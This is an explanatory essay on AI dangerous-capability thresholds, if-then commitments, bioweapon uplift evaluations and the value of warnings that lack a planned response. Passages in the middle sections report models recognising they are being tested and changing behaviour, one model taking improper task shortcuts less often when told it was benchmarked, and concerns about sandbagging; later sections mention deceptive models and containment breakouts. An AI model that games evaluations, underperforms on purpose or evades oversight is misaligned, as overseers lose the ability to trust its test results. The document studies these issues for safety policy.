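# AI dangerous-capability thresholds that have no planned response

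## Capability thresholds, evaluations and if-then commitments

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test their most capable models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. The major developers have also published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises to change how it handles a model. An alarm occurs when a test result reaches a threshold, or comes close enough that the developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached it. The response is whatever the developer does because of the alarm, such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or postponing it.

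Some thresholds have no planned response. A developer's staff may find that a new model could perhaps guide a novice through growing a pathogen, check the matching threshold in company policy, and discover that nobody has decided which safeguards would be enough, who would put them in place, or how to fund them. A planned response would settle those questions before a model reached the threshold. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a partial plan for "Critical", the highest capability level in its framework. The company plans to stop development at that level, but it wrote the threshold before working out which safeguards would let it resume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's instruction to "halt further development" until the company has specified those safeguards.

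In 2025, several developers announced that their new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The value of a threshold with no planned response depends on what people can still do with the warning and how far they can trust it.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Developers usually try to tie thresholds to responses with an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He had helped develop such commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He has disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and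 has a financial interest through her in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can stand in for a weapons expert. It advises a college-educated person with no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model reaches the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

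Developers then need to test whether a model is near that threshold. Because tests are imprecise and models improve in jumps, developers set a warning level below the threshold. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. Anthropic quantified it in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the framework for catastrophic risk that it published in September 2023. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources that go into training, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model just below the warning level at one test could then undergo a fourfold increase before the next and, if the estimates were right, still be below the threshold.

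In Karnofsky's example, a developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both safeguards are necessary because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Neither safeguard was easy to achieve in 2024. Users could get around refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that researchers would solve that problem by any particular date.

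A developer that cannot provide the safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it, and would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared. Because delay requires no new technical knowledge, it can be the planned response to any threshold, including one whose safeguards nobody has invented.

Companies specified these parts in varying detail. Anthropic's RSP uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards, and the company defined the ASL-3 safeguards in advance. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. Sixteen companies promised in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 to produce broadly similar frameworks.

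### Limits and the escape clause

If-then commitments appealed partly for political reasons. People who think a capability is imminent and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same commitment, since the doubters expect to have to do little beyond the testing. The commitments also had a practical appeal, because a company that forecasts the capability in a given number of years knows roughly how long its security team has to prepare and can hire accordingly.

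Karnofsky otherwise made fairly modest claims for if-then commitments. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be good enough to contain them. He argued that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to replace them. He also thought testers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He considered the commitments poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because they work by preventing a catastrophe that someone has foreseen.

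The fallback of delay also has a deliberate exception, because a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, allowing a company to stop complying if an actor outside the commitments came close to building more capable models. METR had drafted stricter wording, which would require a company to first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk. The company would then continue only while working with governments to limit scaling by all developers, including itself, and would state openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

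The clause matters more for thresholds where delay was the only planned response. A company that invokes it there has no plan left beyond whatever candour and lobbying METR's wording would require. If safeguards exist for a threshold, the company can still use the ones it has.

Thresholds with no planned response are likely to be common, given the criteria Karnofsky (2024) proposed for choosing thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A good threshold needs a plausible route to harm and a capability that might emerge relatively soon. The potential damage has to be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one above $10 billion. The safeguards also have to be hard to provide, because if a quick, cheap measure would remove the risk, a developer can just take it and doesn't need a conditional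 promise.

People who follow that advice will put thresholds where safeguards are costly, slow to build or still unknown. One example from Karnofsky's own list is the ability to automate AI research. He wrote that by the time models can do this, it might be important to have a plan for preventing and detecting "rogue" AI, meaning a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes. But he said it was unclear how or when anyone could reliably prevent and detect it. He still wanted companies to write their thresholds early, because researching every part thoroughly first could take years and the capabilities might arrive sooner.

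### From a threshold to a test

Researchers could settle whether an AI model helps novices make and release a particular weapon by recruiting capable people with no relevant training and telling them to do it. Everyone would have basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, half would also have the model, and the researchers would count the successes in each group. Nobody can run this experiment, because each success would release a real weapon. Testers approximate it instead, and cheaper approximations answer the original question less directly.

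The closest test of whether AI helps novices make a dangerous virus is laboratory work on a harmless stand-in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type. In it, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 had the internet without AI. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

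The trial's result is only weak reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did tend to get further through the steps of each task. A pooled analysis estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though anything from a moderate loss to a 2.6-fold gain remained plausible. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

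*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning exercise, which needs no laboratory. Non-experts wrote attack plans, some with an AI model and some with an ordinary search engine, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had produced them. By one measure, expert-level instruction appeared across the weapon types, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A developer that had treated expert-sounding text as proof of danger would have raised alarms about several weapon types, when the comparison with public tools supported only one.

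Sets of questions about biology or chemistry are the quickest and cheapest tests, and were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote. Designers can draw the questions from sessions in which a human expert plays the model and advises novices over chat, which reveals where advice helps most. They deliberately make the questions easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer questions about virology is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a virus, so a poor score is good evidence of safety.

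A high score means much less than a low one. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

Once a model does well on the easy tests for a dangerous capability, only slow and expensive tests can help determine whether it has that capability. Karnofsky proposed that developers prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model might pass and still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way left to check. Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume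 a strong possibility that the capability is present, and act on it. Until someone runs such a test, the developer can no longer show that the risk is low, but cannot show that it is high either.

### Why the readings are uncertain

Testers may miss abilities that different prompts, further training or extra tools could bring out. This failure, known as weak elicitation, makes a model look safer than it is. Hong and colleagues found the same problem among users, as 40 percent of the novices with AI in their study never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model trained on the test questions, or close copies of them, may score well and then fail on a new problem, so designers try to keep their tests off the public web.

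A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In 96 percent of episodes in one AISI test, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models, which had shown almost no such awareness until a few months earlier, had nearly caught up with American ones.

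A model may suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

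*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it measures how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

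One worry with capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) argued that if sandbagging may have occurred, a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, not trustworthy evidence of what it cannot do. Easy tests would then lose their one use, because a poor score would no longer be reassuring.

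### Sensitivity, false positives and predictive value

Medicine has standard terms for these errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous models for which a test raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of models without the dangerous capability for which it raises one anyway. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, and it is usually what the person receiving an alarm most wants to know. It depends on the test and also on the base rate, the proportion of tested models that really have the capability:

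positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent is applied to 1,000 models. If 50 of them have the capability, the test raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are true. If 500 have it, the same test raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90 percent are true. An alarm therefore deserves much less scepticism when dangerous models are common than when they are rare.

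Weak elicitation and sandbagging lower sensitivity, while memorised answers raise the false-positive rate. A safety buffer raises both, because an alarm set to go off earlier catches more dangerous models and more harmless ones. Hospitals can measure these rates for their own alarms by following patients to see who falls ill, but AI developers mostly cannot, because nobody can run the experiment that would show whether an alarm was correct.

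### Four ways a response can be missing

Even a true alarm may bring no response. The reason makes a large difference to what anyone could do about it.

- Nobody knows a safeguard that works. Reliable assurance against rogue AI was in this position when Karnofsky wrote, and doctors face the same situation when an alert announces a condition with no proven treatment. The alarm can still prompt research, or a halt.
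- People know the safeguard but cannot achieve it in time. RAND, a research organisation, has published guidelines for protecting model weights against different kinds of attacker, but strong security takes long preparation, and a company that starts on the day of the alarm may finish too late. An earlier alarm would help here.
- The safeguard exists and nobody has a duty to use it. A company can read the result, agree that it is worrying, and release the model anyway. More accurate tests would not change that; a rule might, or a named person with the authority to stop the release.
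- The safeguard exists and there is too little capacity to apply it, as when a hospital has an effective treatment and not enough nurses. False alarms do the most damage in this situation, because each one takes time away from a patient who needs it.

Delay, the standard fallback, suits a safeguard that needs another year of engineering, because the pause can end when the safeguard is ready. It can also give overstretched staff time to catch up, provided new alarms do not arrive faster than staff can clear them. If nobody knows what safeguard would work, the pause has no end date, and the company is more tempted to use an escape clause with every month that a rival keeps building. Delay is also optional for a company that has no duty to respond.

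## When a warning is worth having without a planned response

### The value of information

Decision theorists measure the worth of a test by what people do differently because of the result. Ronald Howard set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company that is bidding for a contract and could pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid. The company estimates its profit if it bids without the spy, and then its profit if it can choose its bid after learning the figure. The difference is the most it should pay. The same subtraction works for any test:

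value of a test = expected result when the decision can depend on the test − expected result of the best decision without it

If no possible result would change the decision, the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) also subtracts the cost of running the study, so a test that costs money and can't change the decision has a negative net value.

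Under certain conditions, a free test should never do harm, because a sensible person can always ignore the result. I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions, which include that the decision maker's actions do not change the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about, and that the decision maker will later act as planned. AI companies may not meet either condition. Rivals react to what a company does, and extra information can leave people worse off in such strategic settings. A company's managers may also sincerely promise to stop at a threshold, then change their minds when they have a finished model to sell.

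### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of 100 units, and a response would cause a loss of 20 units. The test raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 such models, 8 dangerous and 9 harmless ones would set off the alarm. The test would therefore raise an alarm for 17 percent of models, and 47 percent of those alarms would be correct.

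Without the test, the cheapest course is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 10. If the response removes 90 percent of the loss, using it on every model would cost 21. Using it only after an alarm costs much less:

(17% × 20) + (2% × 100) + (8% × 10) = 3.4 + 2 + 0.8 = 6.2

The first term is the cost of responding, the second is the loss from dangerous models that the test misses, and the third is the loss that remains despite the response. The test is worth 3.8, the difference between 10 and 6.2. A perfect test would be worth 7. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky's primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, includes this saving in its case for conditional promises, which it presents as a way to avoid imposing difficult and costly safeguards on models that pose no such risk.

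Now suppose the best available response removes only 20 percent of the loss. After an alarm, the expected loss is about 47, so responding saves about 9.4 and costs 20. The developer should do nothing, and the expected cost is 10 with or without the test. A more accurate test would not help, because even if the developer knew for certain that the model was dangerous, the response would save 20 and cost 20. A developer that felt obliged to respond to every alarm anyway would have an expected cost of 11.8, so it would be better off without the test. An alarm justifies a response that costs 20 only if the response removes at least 43 percent of the loss.

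The value of a test depends heavily on the chance that a new model is dangerous, which nobody knows. Iskandar suggests calculating the value under every probability that the evidence allows, then reporting the lowest and highest results. With the 90 percent response, the test is worth between 0.9 and 9.6 if the chance of danger is between 5 and 20 percent. A test that cost 3 to run would be worth running at 10 percent but not at 5. The test is worth nothing below about 3.4 percent, because even an alarm would not justify the response, or above about 56 percent, because the developer should then respond even if the test finds no danger.

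A cautious regulator might judge each option by its worst expected result across the plausible probabilities. Iskandar shows that such a regulator can value information more highly than anyone who settles on a single probability. In his example, one action gains 1 in the first situation and loses 1 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Perfect information is worth at most 1 under any single probability, but it is worth 2 to the cautious regulator, who can then count on a gain of 1 instead of planning for a loss of 1. If only one action is available, though, caution does not make information more valuable.

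### Which responses make a test more useful

Adding a response usually makes a decision maker better off, but it can make a test less valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break. At first, she can either do nothing or put the hand in a cast. Adding surgery, which is useful only when she is confident that the break is displaced, makes diagnostic information at least as valuable as before. Stretching and exercises, however, work tolerably well when she is unsure of the diagnosis. If she can prescribe them, a test that shifts her opinion only slightly is worthless, because she would prescribe them whatever the result.

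The AI example can include a catch-all too. Suppose the developer can apply a mild precaution to every model without testing, and that it costs 2 and removes 40 percent of the loss. The expected cost then falls from 10 to 8. Testing and using the 90 percent response after an alarm still has an expected cost of 6.2, so the test is now worth 1.8 instead of 3.8. Having the precaution available doesn't make the developer worse off, but a company that already takes sensible measures with all its models should expect less benefit from an alarm than one that takes none.

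Whitmeyer proves that information becomes more valuable, whatever the information and starting beliefs, only if the payoff from the best available action becomes more convex as a function of those beliefs. Loosely, the decision maker has to gain more from being sure, one way or the other, than from being unsure. If a developer has no response, its payoff is a straight line, and a new option cannot make it less convex. The first response added to a threshold that had none therefore cannot reduce the value of the test, and will raise it if any result would lead the developer to choose differently.

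### Building the response after the alarm

So far the developer has had to use whatever response was available on the day of the alarm. Suppose instead that there is no response at first, but that after an alarm the company can spend 5 on building the one that removes 90 percent of the loss. It then pays the further 20 to use the response only if it is ready in time. If the probability of that is q, then:

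expected cost = 10 + (17% × 5) − 3.8q = 10.85 − 3.8q

The alarm is worth having if q, the chance that the work succeeds, exceeds about 22 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected loss is 8.95, low enough to make the alarm worth having even though nobody had a response when it sounded. This is the simplest argument for thresholds without a planned response.

Waiting for an alarm can even be better than preparing early. If the company spent the 5 in advance and was certain to have the response ready, its expected cost would be 11.2, which is worse than doing nothing, because nine models in ten would never have needed the response. Preparing early becomes the better choice when danger is more likely. At a 30 percent chance of danger, building in advance has an expected cost of 19.6, compared with about 23.9 for waiting for the alarm with an even chance of finishing in time. Companies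 that expect to reach a threshold soon therefore have much less excuse for leaving the response until later.

q depends first on lead time, the interval between the alarm and the harm. A developer can lengthen it with a larger safety buffer, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose an earlier alarm catches 90 percent of dangerous models instead of 80, and doubles the false-positive rate to 20 percent. Only a third of its alarms are true, and the break-even value of q rises from 22 to 50 percent. The earlier alarm is then worth having only if the extra time raises the chance of finishing enough to offset this increase.

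Doctors face the same trade-off. In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a handbook for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner (1968) give the example of an anaemia test for 100 people, 20 of whom have the condition. A strict cut-off finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 healthy people. A looser one finds 19 and wrongly flags 10. Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high number of false positives in screening because a missed case could be a disaster. But a doctor then examines everyone the screening flags, and AI developers often have no quick equivalent of that examination.

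A company needs a budget set aside before the warning, because finding the money afterward uses up lead time. It also needs someone whose job is to start the work. If nobody has that job, the company may spend nothing and build nothing, which leaves the expected cost at 10, the same as with no test. A developer can arrange both the budget and the person before it knows what the safeguard will be, so not knowing is a poor excuse for lacking either.

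The state of the science limits how high q can be. Engineers who know how to build the safeguard can estimate how long it will take. If nobody knows a safeguard that works, the company has to fund research to find one, and any figure for q is close to a guess. A 22 percent chance might be a reasonable hope for better protection of a model's weights, but wishful thinking for reliable control of a model much more capable than its overseers.

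### Effects before any alarm sounds

A published threshold can also be useful before any model reaches it. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says the core question for a developer's safety policy is which capabilities the developer believes it is unprepared to handle safely today. If developers choose thresholds that way, every threshold begins without an adequate response, and the list shows which responses they still need to prepare. Karnofsky likewise said his six candidate capabilities could deserve advance preparation.

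A warning can help people inside a company even without a planned response. A security engineer who wants a larger team can point to a named capability, which is easier to defend at a budget meeting than a general worry about powerful AI. Outsiders can ask what the company has done about each named capability.

The argument is sound only if companies prepare, which is fairly easy to check. If a company has published a threshold, watched its models approach it for two years, and still has no budget or candidate safeguard, the threshold has not focused much effort. The company could also have started the work without a threshold. A threshold adds some pressure and a rough order of priority, which help, but much less than a safeguard would.

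### Common knowledge and the fire alarm

People may also fail to act on a danger because each is unsure what the others think. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked eight groups of three students to complete a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five groups did not react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

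Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the experiment to argue that a fire alarm is mainly a social device. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, and most people who leave a building because of an alarm never see a fire. But an alarm creates what he calls common knowledge. Everyone in the building hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

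Yudkowsky thought there would never be a clear alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People could dispute every early sign, because when a computer does something impressive, they may conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about how close they were to general AI. Yudkowsky therefore objected to people who wanted to postpone safety work until some unspecified future event. He argued that if they were serious, they would already have a schedule of what to start and when.

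Capability thresholds are an attempt to supply the missing alarm. If a developer names a test and a score in advance, it is harder for anyone to dismiss the result afterwards. This is an advantage over 2017, even when no safeguard is ready. A safety researcher who raises concerns is in a stronger position if a model has crossed a published threshold than if a demonstration looked frightening.

But a fire alarm works only partly because it makes the danger common knowledge. Everyone also knows that the response is to leave the building. Yudkowsky's own thought experiment includes both conditions. He asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone agreed on the probability of the danger and on the right policy at that probability. If the policy would then feel easy, the hesitation was social. A threshold without a planned response produces at most agreement on the probability.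 The employees know that their colleagues have seen the result, but each can still wait for somebody else to propose what to do.

Many warnings are also weaker evidence of danger than a crossed threshold. The results show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and colleagues can argue about what they mean, much as they would argue about whether smoke means fire.

One reader of the essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and that training might work even when the signal is ambiguous. A company could rehearse an alarm whose safeguard does not exist yet, to find out who would call the meeting and who could hold back the release. Yudkowsky gave similar advice to people who planned to work on AI safety later. He told them to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it even if it was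 not good enough. A developer that did this for each threshold without a planned response would soon have at least a bad plan for each one, which would be easier to improve than having no plan.

He was pessimistic about institutions that had done none of this. He argued that if an organisation is making many mistakes at once, one more alarm will not suddenly make it competent, and that organisations that would respond well to an alarm have usually started preparing already. This is too strong as a universal rule, since companies do sometimes reform after a shock, but it is a good reason to estimate q from what a company has already done and to give little weight to what it expects to do under pressure.

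### Stopping as the default

A developer can still stop when nobody knows the right safeguard. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks AI companies to behave as if they had written commitments several years ago. It lists what someone in 2020 might have chosen as reasons to pause, including a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims, a model that breaks out of containment in a toy example, and a model with some ability to act on its own. AI models have since met, or nearly met, all of these conditions. The author concludes that companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate, and that the pause should last until AI safety researchers at least agree on the safeguards and the companies have put them fully in place.

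On this view, a missing safeguard strengthens the case for stopping. The author adds that a pause is due once a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it is not yet definitely dangerous. In the worked example, if stopping costs 20 and removes 90 percent of the loss, a threshold that defaults to stopping is worth 3.8, the same as if a technical safeguard existed.

The imagined list from 2020 is a weaker part of the argument, because nobody signed those commitments and a writer who chooses the triggers afterwards can pick ones that models have already met. "Some degree" of ability to act independently is also a very low bar. Many models that cleared it have been useful and have caused no catastrophe, so clearing it would be a poor predictor of one. The general point still holds, because companies could choose better triggers now, for capabilities that no model has yet shown, and specify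 stopping as the response to each.

Safety researchers disagree about a great deal, so a company that waited for them to agree might wait indefinitely. OpenAI's planned halt at its "Critical" level could also last indefinitely. A default response would be easier to carry out if it began with a fixed period, a research budget and a date on which a named group had to decide whether to extend it.

A more serious difficulty is that people may doubt that one company would stop alone, and that stopping would help. A pause prevents only the harm that the paused company would have caused. If a rival releases a similar model a few months later, much of the loss happens anyway. In the example, a pause that costs 20 is worthwhile only if it removes at least 43 percent of the loss, so it is not worthwhile if rivals would cause more than 57 percent regardless.

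A promise to pause can also lack credibility when pausing would be good for the world. The company bears all the losses from stopping, in sales and perhaps staff, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Even if stopping removed all the danger, a company that would bear less than 43 percent of the loss from a catastrophe would serve its own interests better by breaking the promise. Rivals and governments can work this out in advance and will not plan on the pause happening. Karnofsky's escape clause for companies with a rival close behind openly allows for the same problem.

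This reply is strong against a long pause by one company and much weaker against a short one. If a pause of a few weeks costs 5, it is worthwhile if it removes at least about 11 percent of the loss. It might do so if it gave engineers time to fix a known security weakness, but a short pause for a danger that nobody understands would mostly postpone the loss. The reply also gives no reason to prefer carrying on to stopping together. If companies would break a promise to stop because their rivals would carry on, a law or agreement that binds all of them would remove that reason, and a shared threshold would then help decide when everyone has to stop.

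### The medical rule against screening without treatment

Medicine took a stricter view of such warnings long before AI developers had to consider them. Wilson, a medical officer at Britain's Ministry of Health, and Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, proposed ten principles for deciding when to look for disease in people who feel well. The second, which they called "perhaps the most important" of the criteria, is that there should be an accepted treatment for patients whom the screening identifies. The third is that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available, so an accepted treatment is not enough if patients cannot get it.

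Wilson and Jungner argued that telling someone about a condition that early treatment has not been shown to help may harm them, and may commit them to unpleasant treatment for life. A survey using a common definition of diabetes at the time implied that about 13 percent of adults in England and Wales had the disease. Nobody knew whether treating the borderline cases improved their prospects, so Wilson and Jungner concluded that there was no case for alerting these people until researchers found out.

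Wilson and Jungner separated case-finding, which aims to bring people to treatment, from surveys, which aim to learn how common a condition is and how it develops. They still supported surveys of conditions that had no accepted treatment, and wanted researchers to use them to organise randomised trials of early treatment. They wanted this done quickly, because once doctors regard a treatment as normal, they will think it unethical to withhold it from a comparison group, and nobody will find out whether it works.

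AI developers could make the same separation. A company with no planned response to a capability can still measure it every few months, publish the trend and test safeguards on its current models, without announcing a threshold that implies action. The trend alone would give most of the preparation time that an alarm would. The company would mainly lose the social effect of a threshold that everyone can see a model cross.

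The medical rule only partly applies to AI, because the patient in Wilson and Jungner's argument both receives the alert and may be harmed by it. When an AI test raises an alarm, the company receives it, but most of the people at risk are outside the company, and sparing the company an unwelcome result does not help them. The company can also decline to release the AI causing the danger, an option no patient has. The rule is therefore a poor reason for a company to avoid testing, though it is still a good guide to whether an alarm will be useful.

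### Costs to other alarms

The worked example treats each alarm as a separate event, but in practice the same people receive all of them, and an alarm that leads to nothing may change how they treat the next one. Hospital staff who receive many useless alerts, for example, begin to ignore them or respond late.

A little habituation can cancel the benefit of an extra alarm. With an even chance of building a response in time, the company gains 1.05 from the threshold without a planned response. Suppose it also has a second threshold with the same numbers and a working response, from which it gains 3.8. If staff get used to the first alarm and ignore 28 percent of the alarms from the second, the gain from the first threshold is wiped out. If they ignore half, the company loses 1.9 and would have been better off without the first threshold.

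Frontier developers raise far fewer alarms than a hospital ward does, so alarm fatigue is probably a smaller problem for them than precedent. If a company releases a model after an alarm and nothing bad happens, its managers can cite that release the next time, even though most releases would turn out well by luck if the chance of danger were 10 percent.

Outsiders can lose trust in a similar way. Wilson and Jungner summarised three American papers from around 1950, which warned that screening without provision for follow-up and treatment would inevitably fall into disrepute, and that large numbers of fruitless referrals would damage public health agencies' relations with doctors and the public. An AI company risks the same reaction if it repeatedly announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability and then carries on much as before. People may decide that the danger was never real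 or that the company's promises are worthless, and either conclusion would make a later, better-founded alarm less effective.

The same papers suggested that screening could create a false sense of security. A legislator who reads that a company has a threshold for models that can automate AI research may reasonably assume that somebody knows what to do when a model reaches it, and turn to a more urgent subject. This harm can occur even if no model ever triggers the warning, but it is also the easiest to prevent. The company can state beside the threshold that it has no adequate safeguard yet, who is working on one, and what will happen if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

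The pressure to misread a test is harder to remove. A company whose only response is an open-ended halt could lose a product and its place in the market by admitting that a model has crossed the threshold, whereas a company with a safeguard ready would only have to pay to use it. The evidence is usually ambiguous enough to support a less alarming interpretation. Anthropic's higher thresholds, which had no workable safeguards, provide some evidence that this pressure affects risk assessments. In the worked example, the test loses half its value if evaluators explain away half of all alarms, even when the response works perfectly. A company can reduce the pressure by having people outside the product team interpret the result and by choosing a first response it can afford.

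## Anthropic's weapons threshold of May 2025, which had safeguards written in advance

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It had written the standard for those safeguards in advance, so the threshold had a planned response.

### The threshold and the tests

The threshold, called CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, set two standards for models that reached the threshold. One required safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the other required strong protection against theft of its weights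 by non-state attackers.

The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, so specific people had a duty to respond.

Anthropic started preparing long before it tested Opus 4. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, including the classifiers and access controls it would use seven months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on some stand-ins for weapons tasks. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, the company then decided to use stronger protections for its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections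 ready early and expected to need practice with them. Anthropic therefore had enough warning from a weaker model to begin its response before it tested Opus 4.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 reports mixed results.

| Test | Levels set in advance | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to people with only the internet | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
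| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% suggests it is present | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent. All the participants made critical errors.

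The ratio of 2.53 was below the level that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that level to rule out the capability. This was sensible because the groups were tiny. Each average had a margin of 13 points, so at the extremes of both margins the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. The trial was also much better suited to ruling danger out than to confirming it. Even a perfect score would have been only four times the internet group's average, so the ratio could not have reached the upper level of five.

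The other evidence was just as hard to combine. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many people. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons questions. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer informative because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the average expert on it. Anthropic left chemical, nuclear and radiological testing to government partners, so its published evidence is almost entirely about biology.

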